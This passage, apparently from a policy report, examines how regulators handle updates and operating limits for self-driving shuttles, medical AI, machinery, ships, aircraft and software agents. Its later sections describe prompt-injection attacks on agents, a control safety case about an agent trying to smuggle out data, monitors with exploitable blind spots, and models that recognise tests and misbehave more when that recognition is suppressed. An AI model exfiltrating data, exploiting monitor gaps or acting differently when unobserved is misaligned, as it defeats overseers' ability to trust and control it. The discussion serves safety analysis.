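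The manufacturer carries out the second step, which determines how much the authority sees. This works well when an update changes something listed in the approval documents, such as the maximum speed. But a retrained network may have the same speed limit, sensors and ODD and still fail to detect cyclists at dusk. An honest manufacturer might then conclude that no approved parameter has changed. Returning to a previous version also does not help if a bad update installs correctly, because it is a remedy for failed installations.

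UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that AI-related updates should not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. This criterion addresses behaviour more directly than a list of parameters does, but someone still has to decide which changes are significant. Version 2 of the shuttle's software changes the result in only 1.3% of scenarios, but these include every failure the manufacturer had fixed.

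The question is also unsettled in GTR 26 and R185, whose second-phase list includes "system updates and thresholds". Countries that do not apply R156 depend more on what the ADS texts contain. The UK proposed an annex on software updates in September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025). Sandhu and colleagues report that the adopted framework requires manufacturers to maintain processes for updates. It also requires vehicles to support *remote termination*, which disables the driving system until someone restores authorisation, so a manufacturer can stop a fleet if an update proves dangerous.

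### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats a change as a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and the change either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

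The Act adds an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its documentation states that the software will retrain every month on new applications and that its error rate will stay below 5% for men and for women. If the rates are 3% and 4% after retraining, the software needs no new assessment. If retraining pushes the rate for women to 9%, the change is outside the plan and very likely affects compliance. Using the software to choose whom to dismiss would change its purpose, even without any change to the program.

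The exception depends on how precisely the provider describes the changes. "The system will improve with experience" describes almost any future version, and a provider who could rely on it would never need another assessment. The error limits in the example are much more useful because the provider or an inspector can check them. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, so it is also the first to judge whether a change was substantial.

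Shuttles and cars are outside this procedure, but the idea of planned change could transfer to vehicle rules quite easily.

### A change plan approved in advance

US medical-device law has the most developed version of that idea. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. Under FDA guidance, which became final for AI software in December 2024, the plan should describe the modifications, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance covers changes that go to all devices and changes that vary by hospital, whether they are made automatically or by engineers.

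Take an imaginary program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults. Its plan could be as follows.

- **Modifications:** the company may retrain the network on new X-rays, including those from two additional makes of scanner. It may not change the patients or the condition that the program is for.
- **Protocol:** specialists label the new images without seeing the program's answers. The company keeps 2,000 test images away from the engineers, and a new version must match or beat the authorised one on every measure below.
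- **Impact assessment:** retraining might make the program worse on rarer kinds of image, so the protocol tests images from portable scanners separately. If a released version does badly in use, the company will restore the previous one.

The company retrains the network and gets these results.

| Measure | Authorised version | Retrained version | Within the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found | 368 of 400 | 376 of 400 | Yes |
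| False alarms | 128 of 1,600 | 112 of 1,600 | Yes |
| Collapsed lungs found with portable scanners | 54 of 60 | 50 of 60 | No |

The new version is better overall but worse for patients on portable scanners, who are often too ill to be moved. The company cannot release it under the plan. It can retrain the system again, or submit a new application and argue that the overall gain outweighs the loss.

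With only 60 test images, a retrained version that truly finds 90% of collapsed lungs on portable images would score below 54, and so be wrongly rejected, about 39% of the time. A larger sample would make this error less common. Repeated attempts raise the chance that an inadequate version passes. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, a company that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming the attempts are independent. The protocol should therefore count every attempt and require new test images after a few attempts.

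Comparing each new version with the authorised version keeps small losses from adding up. If each version could instead be one percentage point worse than the *previous* one, ten updates could take the detection rate from 92% to 82% without breaking the rule. Similarly, under the statute, a company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one that changed later under a plan.

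Changes to a driving system are harder to plan for than changes to a program that reads X-rays. A set of 2,000 labelled images measures most of what the lung program does, because the program's answer on one image does not affect the next. But when the shuttle brakes earlier, the cars behind it respond and the rest of the scenario changes, so a plan for the shuttle would need simulation as well as recorded data. The plan's limits would be only as reliable as the simulator.

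### Self-evolving machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, allows machines to learn in use but restricts what they may do as a result. It covers industrial machines but not vehicles under the EU's road-vehicle approval rules. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour or logic", its control system must not cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

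Suppose a robot arm's task is to stack boxes from a conveyor onto a shelf, and its movement space is the area inside a fence. The arm may learn a better grip or a shorter path. A separate controller that does not learn can cut the power if the arm reaches beyond the fence, so an auditor can check that limit without understanding the arm's neural network.

Limiting a robot arm's movement space is not enough to protect people who can enter that space. An arm that learns to move twice as fast carries four times the kinetic energy and needs longer to stop. The rule on safety functions covers this change if the manufacturer included speed among the limits.

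The regulation also requires that machines with software-based safety systems be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year, and to log new versions of safety software for five years. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, an outside body must take part in the conformity assessment. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether these rules cover a network that learned in the factory and then stayed fixed.

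A shuttle could use the same method in part. A simple, unchanging controller could keep it on its 8 km loop and below 40 km/h, whatever the network's output. But the fence protects people mainly by keeping them out, while the shuttle's movement space is open to everyone in town, so it could still hit someone while staying on its route and under its speed limit.

### Freezing, approving changes or approving limits

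Regulators have three basic options: forbid changes after approval, require approval for each change, or approve limits in advance and audit how the manufacturer makes changes within them.

Freezing a product after approval means the approval evidence still applies to the software in use, and it requires little from the authority. But it also preserves every fault. Under a freeze, Waymo could not have corrected its vehicles' behaviour around school buses, and no manufacturer could fix a security hole. Streets would also keep changing, so the frozen system would gradually become less suited to them. A complete freeze makes sense mainly for small parts that must be reliable and rarely need improvement, such as the shuttle's speed limiter. Banning learning in the vehicle but allowing tested updates keeps much of the benefit of a freeze and avoids most of the drawbacks.

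Approving each change puts an independent check at the moment when the old evidence lapses. The drawback is delay. Suppose an update would prevent *h* injuries a month and approval takes *T* months. Waiting costs *hT* injuries. If there is a probability *p* that the update contains a serious fault that the authority would catch, and the fault would otherwise injure *H* people before the manufacturer withdrew it, review prevents *pH* injuries on average. Review reduces injuries if

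*pH > hT*

Suppose an update to a self-driving car would prevent one injury a month and approval takes two months. Waiting for approval would then lead to two injuries. If one update in 20 has a fault that would injure 30 people, review prevents an average of 1.5 injuries per update, assuming it catches such faults, so it does slightly more harm than good. For an update that only makes the ride smoother, review is clearly worthwhile because waiting causes no injuries. Authorities could therefore let manufacturers release urgent safety repairs immediately and review them afterwards, while other updates wait for approval. Manufacturers would have to release the two kinds of update separately, which is hard with an end-to-end model because the same retraining may fix a fault and change the ride.

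Staffing is the other constraint. If 30 manufacturers each released an update every month and each review took one assessor 15 working days, the authority would need about 25 full-time assessors for updates alone. A large country could afford that many, but people who can judge a driving model are scarce.

#### The Dutch proposal

The AI management system that the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 would also govern how a company changes its models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would add a layer to the management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and would remove the need to re-approve model updates or run product-specific AI tests.

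There is a good case for this proposal because manufacturers could release repairs as soon as they had tested them, the rules would not depend on one type of model, and authorities would not have to write tests that soon became outdated. It also follows existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, so companies would not have to start from nothing.

An audit of a manufacturer's change procedures can miss faults in the product itself. A manufacturer with excellent change control can still produce a version of the shuttle's software with four new failures, and the auditor may not look at that version at all. The breast-implant scandal showed that a certified process can coexist with a dangerous product for a long time. The standards offer limited help, because ISO/IEC 42001 is too general to specify how many new failures a shuttle may have. According to DIN's *Information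 technology*, a summary from the German standards body, it applies to any organisation, whatever its size or type.

The proposal also fits poorly with UNECE's advice that certification should resume when an update significantly modifies a certified function. R185's driving requirements would still apply to the updated vehicle, as the Dutch could reply, but only the manufacturer would have checked before release that the vehicle met them.

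The Dutch proposal has the audited process of the FDA's plans but lacks their limits on the product. Adding those limits would answer much of the criticism.

#### Limits that an authority could approve

For the shuttle, an authority might accept in advance any update that keeps the same ODD and sensors, fails no more often than the approved version in any class of scenario, and causes no new collision with a pedestrian in simulation. The manufacturer would send the case-by-case results before release, and the authority would run its secret scenarios. Any update outside these limits would need approval.

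The ban on new pedestrian collisions could keep a more harmful version on the road. If all the failures in the two-version example were pedestrian collisions of similar frequency and severity, version 2 would halve the harm, but the rule would keep version 1 in use. To avoid this, the authority could let the manufacturer release version 2 with a lower speed limit or a changed route in the four places where it fails, and remove the restrictions after a further repair. Such restrictions address only the failures that testing has found, so the release should also be gradual.

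Suppose the manufacturer has 1,000 shuttles in different towns, each running ten hours a day, and an update contains a fault that causes a dangerous event once in 10,000 hours. If all the shuttles receive the update at once, there will be about one such event a day. If only 50 receive it for the first ten days, the expected number of events in that time is 0.5, with a 39% chance of at least one. The trial will often miss the fault, but it greatly reduces the number of people exposed while engineers look for it. Engineers can also run the new version alongside the old one, without letting it control the shuttle, and compare their decisions. This exposes nobody to the fault, but engineers will not see how other people would have reacted to the new version's decisions.

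The authority also needs a way to check vehicles after release. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) points out that newer EU vehicle rules set requirements across a range of conditions, and that market surveillance lets regulators retest production vehicles against those requirements. The authority could borrow an updated shuttle and test it in situations of its own choosing. If it found a fault, the manufacturer would have to explain why its own process had missed it.

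This combination is probably the best available policy for most updates. It is weakest for end-to-end models, because even a small retraining can change any behaviour, so the limits have to cover every behaviour. Until regression tests for these models are more reliable, authorities have good reason to approve each major update individually. RDW's approach to exemptions comes close to this.

All three policies apply only when the software changes, so none of them would require anyone to act when the hedge grows or pedestrians become bolder. Approval therefore also needs a review date. A convenient time would be when manufacturers submit the annual safety data that R185 will require. The shuttle's operator could survey the loop again each year, count how often people step out at close range, and compare both results with the figures in the safety case.

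## Aircraft, ships, robots and software agents

An operator can survey the shuttle's loop every year because it is only 8 km long and the shuttle never leaves it. Aircraft and ships travel much further, but engineers can still list most of the conditions these vehicles meet, such as wind, visibility and traffic. Regulators in both fields have adapted the operational design domain to aircraft and ships.

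### Two domains for one aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for two descriptions of operating conditions in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The *operational domain* covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers the component that contains the trained model in more detail. A carmaker instead writes one ODD for each driving feature, however many neural networks the feature uses.

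Aviation needs the second description because the same system-level condition can give a network different inputs. Suppose the condition is "runway visible from 5 km" and the runway is 45 m wide. At that distance, a landing aircraft's camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60° view would show the runway about 34 pixels wide, while one with 2,000 pixels across the same view would show it about 17 pixels wide. With the second camera, a network trained only on runways at least 25 pixels wide would receive images outside its training range until the aircraft was about 3.4 km away.

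EASA expects engineers to use the ODD when they select training data and when they monitor the system in flight. The EU's list of documents for automated vehicles does not mention training data, so an auditor has a clearer reason to ask for that data under the aviation guidance.

In conventional avionics, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but nobody can do this for a trained network. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog's guide to EASA's latest draft, reports that the agency calls the two domains a "proxy" for this traceability. They let an authority establish that an output occurred within declared limits, which is useful but much less informative than knowing why it occurred.

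The proxy is weakest when engineers cannot fully specify the operating conditions, which is also when they need it most. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot specify these conditions fully. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the system into requirements for the network. An earlier paper from the same German research centre, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), used the road taxonomy in ISO 34503 as a starting point.

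None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to operations in which the human is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. This extension is difficult because an aircraft cannot pull over, and less autonomous systems rely on the pilot as the fallback.

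### The operational envelope of a ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the code has applied since 1 July, on a voluntary basis, to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Governments will gain experience with it before adopting a mandatory version. The IMO's road map schedules adoption for 2030 and entry into force for 1 January 2032.

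The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), also uses two levels. Each autonomous system has an ODD, and the ship has an *operational envelope*, which describes its capabilities and limits. The envelope covers weather, area, radio coverage and traffic (for example, a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles). It also covers the division of work between people and software, which the shuttle's table leaves out.

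Suppose an autonomous coaster has a camera system that needs two nautical miles of visibility, and fog reduces visibility to one.

1. The camera system is outside its ODD. The ship slows down and relies on radar, which keeps it inside its envelope. The code calls this a *degraded state*.
2. The radar fails as well, and the ship leaves its envelope. It enters a *fallback state* that its designers defined in advance, such as holding position in open water and alerting the remote operator.
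3. The engine fails and the ship drifts towards the coast. No fallback state covers this, so the company activates a contingency plan and sends for a tug.

The IMO's definition of an ODD includes component failures, which HORIBA MIRA wanted in a separate equipment list for road vehicles. Including them is more realistic but makes the domain much larger. Twelve systems that can each be working or degraded give 4,096 combinations for each kind of weather.

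A ship's fallback also has to last longer. The shuttle can stop in 21 seconds and wait for help, but a ship in a storm may be hours from shelter. Under the code, designers should therefore show that the ship can stay safely in a fallback state and recover from it. Depending on the risk, the ship may need several independent fallback states.

The code for autonomous ships calls for more human control than the UN vehicle rules, which allow systems that need no person at all. Under the code, every autonomous ship should have a human master, on board or ashore, who can intervene, and crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over. This is practical because a ship usually has minutes to avoid a collision. For example, two ships six nautical miles apart and heading towards each other at 12 knots each would meet in 15 minutes.

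Approval also works differently for ships, each of which needs its own certificate and an annual survey. A software update that could affect a system's stability may require an additional survey. If a remote centre has approval to control one ship and its owner adds a second, the authority may have to review the assumptions behind that approval. A similar rule would be sensible for the shuttle's dispatcher. The overall standard in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) is the safety expected of a conventional ship. Authorities face much the same problem in measuring this as they do with the standard of a competent and careful driver.

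### A household robot

Some of the operating conditions for a home robot that follows spoken requests fit the format used for road vehicles. The manufacturer can specify level floors, at least 100 lux of light and objects of up to 2 kg, but the requests are harder to specify. If the robot understands 30 verbs, 200 kinds of object and 20 places, its owner can make 120,000 requests of the simplest form, with one verb, one object and one place. Most of these could be harmless or dangerous depending on who is in the room.

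The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) proposes that researchers define an agent's scope before evaluation by placing the agent in a hierarchy of tasks. One study of a household agent might come under "household, object manipulation, indoor" and another under "household navigation". Without such labels, researchers can report in both studies that an agent generalises and mean quite different things.

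The hierarchy would help a buyer compare test results, but it is too coarse for a safety limit. "Bring me the bottle from under the sink" counts as indoor object manipulation whether the bottle contains water or bleach, and whether the speaker is an adult or a four-year-old. The robot could meet every limit on light, weight and speed and still hand bleach to the child.

### An operating domain for a software agent

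A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, receives the result and chooses again. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes this loop and distinguishes general-purpose agents, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet, from domain-specific agents, which have only the tools needed for a fixed range of tasks.

Suppose a small building firm uses an agent to deal with its suppliers. Its domain in the road format could look like this.

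| Attribute | Permitted range | Can software measure it during use? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Answer suppliers' questions; check, file and pay invoices | No, someone has to interpret each request |
| Tools | Read and send mail; read and write files in one folder; make payments | Yes |
| Payments | Up to €500 each and €2,000 a day, to 40 approved accounts | Yes |
| Data | Invoices and contracts, but no personnel records | Partly: it can check the folder, but not reliably what people saved there |
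| Incoming mail | Genuine business messages | No |
| Users | Three named employees | Partly: it can check the login, but not who is typing |
| Duration | Up to 30 minutes or 200 steps per task | Yes |

Engineers could put much of this into a solver. Rafie and colleagues built a tool with fixed logical operators and a taxonomy that users can adapt to other fields. It would find a contradiction between two payment limits but could not determine whether a message is genuine.

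Rainfall was hard to measure for the shuttle, but it at least has a unit, whereas there is no unit for how genuine a message is, and people who send false messages try to make them look genuine. This also weakens the evidence from past use, because attackers, unlike weather, choose when and how to act. Ten thousand messages without an attack would therefore not be good evidence about the next thousand.

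In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. With a single email, an attacker could make Copilot send them private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

The duration row has no close equivalent for the shuttle. A test of short tasks is weak evidence about how the agent will perform on long ones. If the agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, its mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them, it completes 200 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. With a limit of 50 steps, the figure is 78%.

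### Bounding the actions instead of the situations

The firm can list what its agent can do, even though it cannot predict every message the agent might receive. If someone checks the bank account every Monday, the payment limits cap a week's losses at €14,000. The firm can calculate this figure without knowing which frauds are likely or whether any of them was foreseeable.

EASA's aviation guidance contains a similar idea, the *allocation scheme*, which covers all the tasks that a system may ever receive. In its example, a system that manages altitude can move the flaps and set the thrust but has no access to functions that do not affect altitude. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that certifying intelligent machines is not enough, and that aviation must also define the authority under which they operate. For example, someone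 has to decide whether an air taxi may choose a new route in mid-flight.

Limits on actions work best when even the worst permitted action is tolerable. This is true of a €500 payment but not of full thrust at the wrong moment. The shuttle can only steer, accelerate and brake, but any of these can kill someone in the wrong situation, so its manufacturer still has to study the situations it may encounter. The household robot falls in between, because a limit on force, like the Machinery Regulation's limits on movement, would prevent crushed fingers but would not keep the bleach away from the child.

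Sending email is the most difficult permission for the building firm, because one message can disclose every price the firm has agreed. Simon Willison, a software developer, argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is dangerous if it can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send information out. Any two of these may be safe enough, but all three together let a stranger get the agent to send them the data. As with the shuttle's wet hill, the table permits each condition separately and does not show the combination.

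The firm could remove one of the three, for example by having an employee approve every outgoing message. It could also control how information moves between them. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues used one model to plan actions from the user's request alone and a second, which had no tools, to read untrusted text. Ordinary code tracked where each piece of data came from and blocked forbidden transfers. With provable security, the agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

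That is a fairly small loss of usefulness for a strong guarantee. But the guarantee covers how information flows, not whether what the agent reads is true. If an employee asks the agent to pay a forged invoice, every transfer is still permitted.

#### What the agent does when it is unsure

An agent usually has an easier fallback than a vehicle, because a task such as paying an invoice can generally wait until the next day. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents doing high-stakes work should ask for clarification or abstain, since either is better than a confident error.

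Stopping the agent halfway through a task is riskier. If it pays an invoice and stops before recording the payment, the next run may pay it again. Designers need to define the stopped state and how the agent leaves it in advance, as the IMO expects for ships. They could have the agent record each intended payment before making it and check the bank's records before any retry.

### Safety cases for general systems

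Researchers have begun to write safety cases for general-purpose AI, and some of these cases don't list operating conditions. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out confidential data. Their top claim is that the company's safeguards would stop the agent even if it tried. In a test environment, a human team builds versions of the agent that attempt the theft. The argument depends on three further claims: that the team got the best possible performance out of the agent, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the results.

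This is stricter than a road safety case in one respect, because a road safety case does not assume that the shuttle will deliberately try to hit people. It is also much narrower, since it covers only one kind of harm. The claim about real use can fail in the same way as the claim that a simulator matches the road.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to deliberate misuse of an AI assistant. A hypothetical developer pays experts to get round the safeguards, measures how much effort they need, and uses a numerical model to estimate how many real attackers would give up. The developer updates the estimate while the assistant is in use, so the safety case is partly a monitoring plan.

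*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to traditional safety engineering. It applies one structure to narrow and general-purpose AI, and ties the argument to the whole system and the context in which people use it. The building firm's safety case would therefore cover its particular agent, the permissions that agent has and the employees who use it, because a case for the underlying model alone would give little evidence about whether the firm's invoices are safe.

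### When a model recognises a test

All these cases rely on tests, and a general-purpose model may detect that it is in one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A language model can develop this ability without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers had to program to recognise an emissions test.

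The finding makes a clean test result weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. By the 3/*n* rule, its rate of misconduct is probably below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 are direct evidence about its behaviour when it suspects nothing, and they are compatible with a rate as high as about 7%. The finding does not establish that the model behaves worse when it suspects nothing. The problem would also be smaller if the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, because its behaviour in tests would then be more representative.

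Earlier models also had this ability. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model of the time scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and people scored 0.92.

An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by making them more realistic, which is easier for software than for vehicles. She could copy the firm's mailbox from last month, connect the agent to a dummy bank and let it work through the same messages. With access to the model's internals, she can also suppress signals linked to recognising tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and found that misbehaviour increased somewhat in some cases. This suggests that recognising the tests had improved the model's results, though suppressing signals in a network may also disturb other things.

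### Narrow approval or oversight of the maker

One way to handle products with unlimited uses is to approve them only for specific uses. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that a general model has too many applications for anyone to evaluate its risk without a defined operating envelope. EASA's latest draft is similarly restricted. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it covers AI built for specific jobs and places artificial general intelligence outside what authorities can now certify. It allows ready-made language models in some aviation uses but strictly limits how critical those uses may be. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements specific to each domain.

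This approach gives an assessor definite limits to check. The building firm's agent is restricted to a few tools, a maximum payment and a maximum number of steps, and an assessor can try to make it exceed each limit. But the software has to enforce the limits, and Tesla's software did not enforce the ones in the Autopilot manual. Approving each use separately would also be slow. If a general agent had 300 common uses and each took 15 working days to assess, one assessor would need about 20 years.

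The alternative is to audit how the maker develops the system and to watch what the system does. The UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The EU AI Act already partly takes this approach for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whatever the models are eventually used for.

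Software agents are well suited to monitoring in one respect, because every action they take can be recorded. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of an agent's attempts to steal data, and the company shuts the agent down at the first catch. On average, about 0.05 attempts would succeed before the shutdown. That is reassuring if the thefts would be small, but not if a single one would be catastrophic. The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, which would be false if an agent found a blind spot and used it repeatedly.

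The volume of records is another difficulty. A thousand firms that each give an agent 50 tasks a day, at 200 steps per task, produce ten million steps a day. Another AI model would have to read most of them, and it might miss the same problems the agent does. Reading the records also raises a privacy problem, because they include the firms' mail. Oversight may also get harder as models improve, which is the subject of *Loss of Oversight*, the institute's full report (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026).

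The choice between the two approaches should probably depend on what the product can do without a person checking it. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. It also suggests that a tool people rely on without such checks should meet requirements proportionate to the risk. By that reasoning, an agent that drafts replies for an employee to read could go on sale under general oversight of its maker. An assessor would have to approve and test the limits on the same agent's authority before it could send messages and move money unattended. A household robot could fetch cups under general oversight but would need specific approval to hand out medicines.
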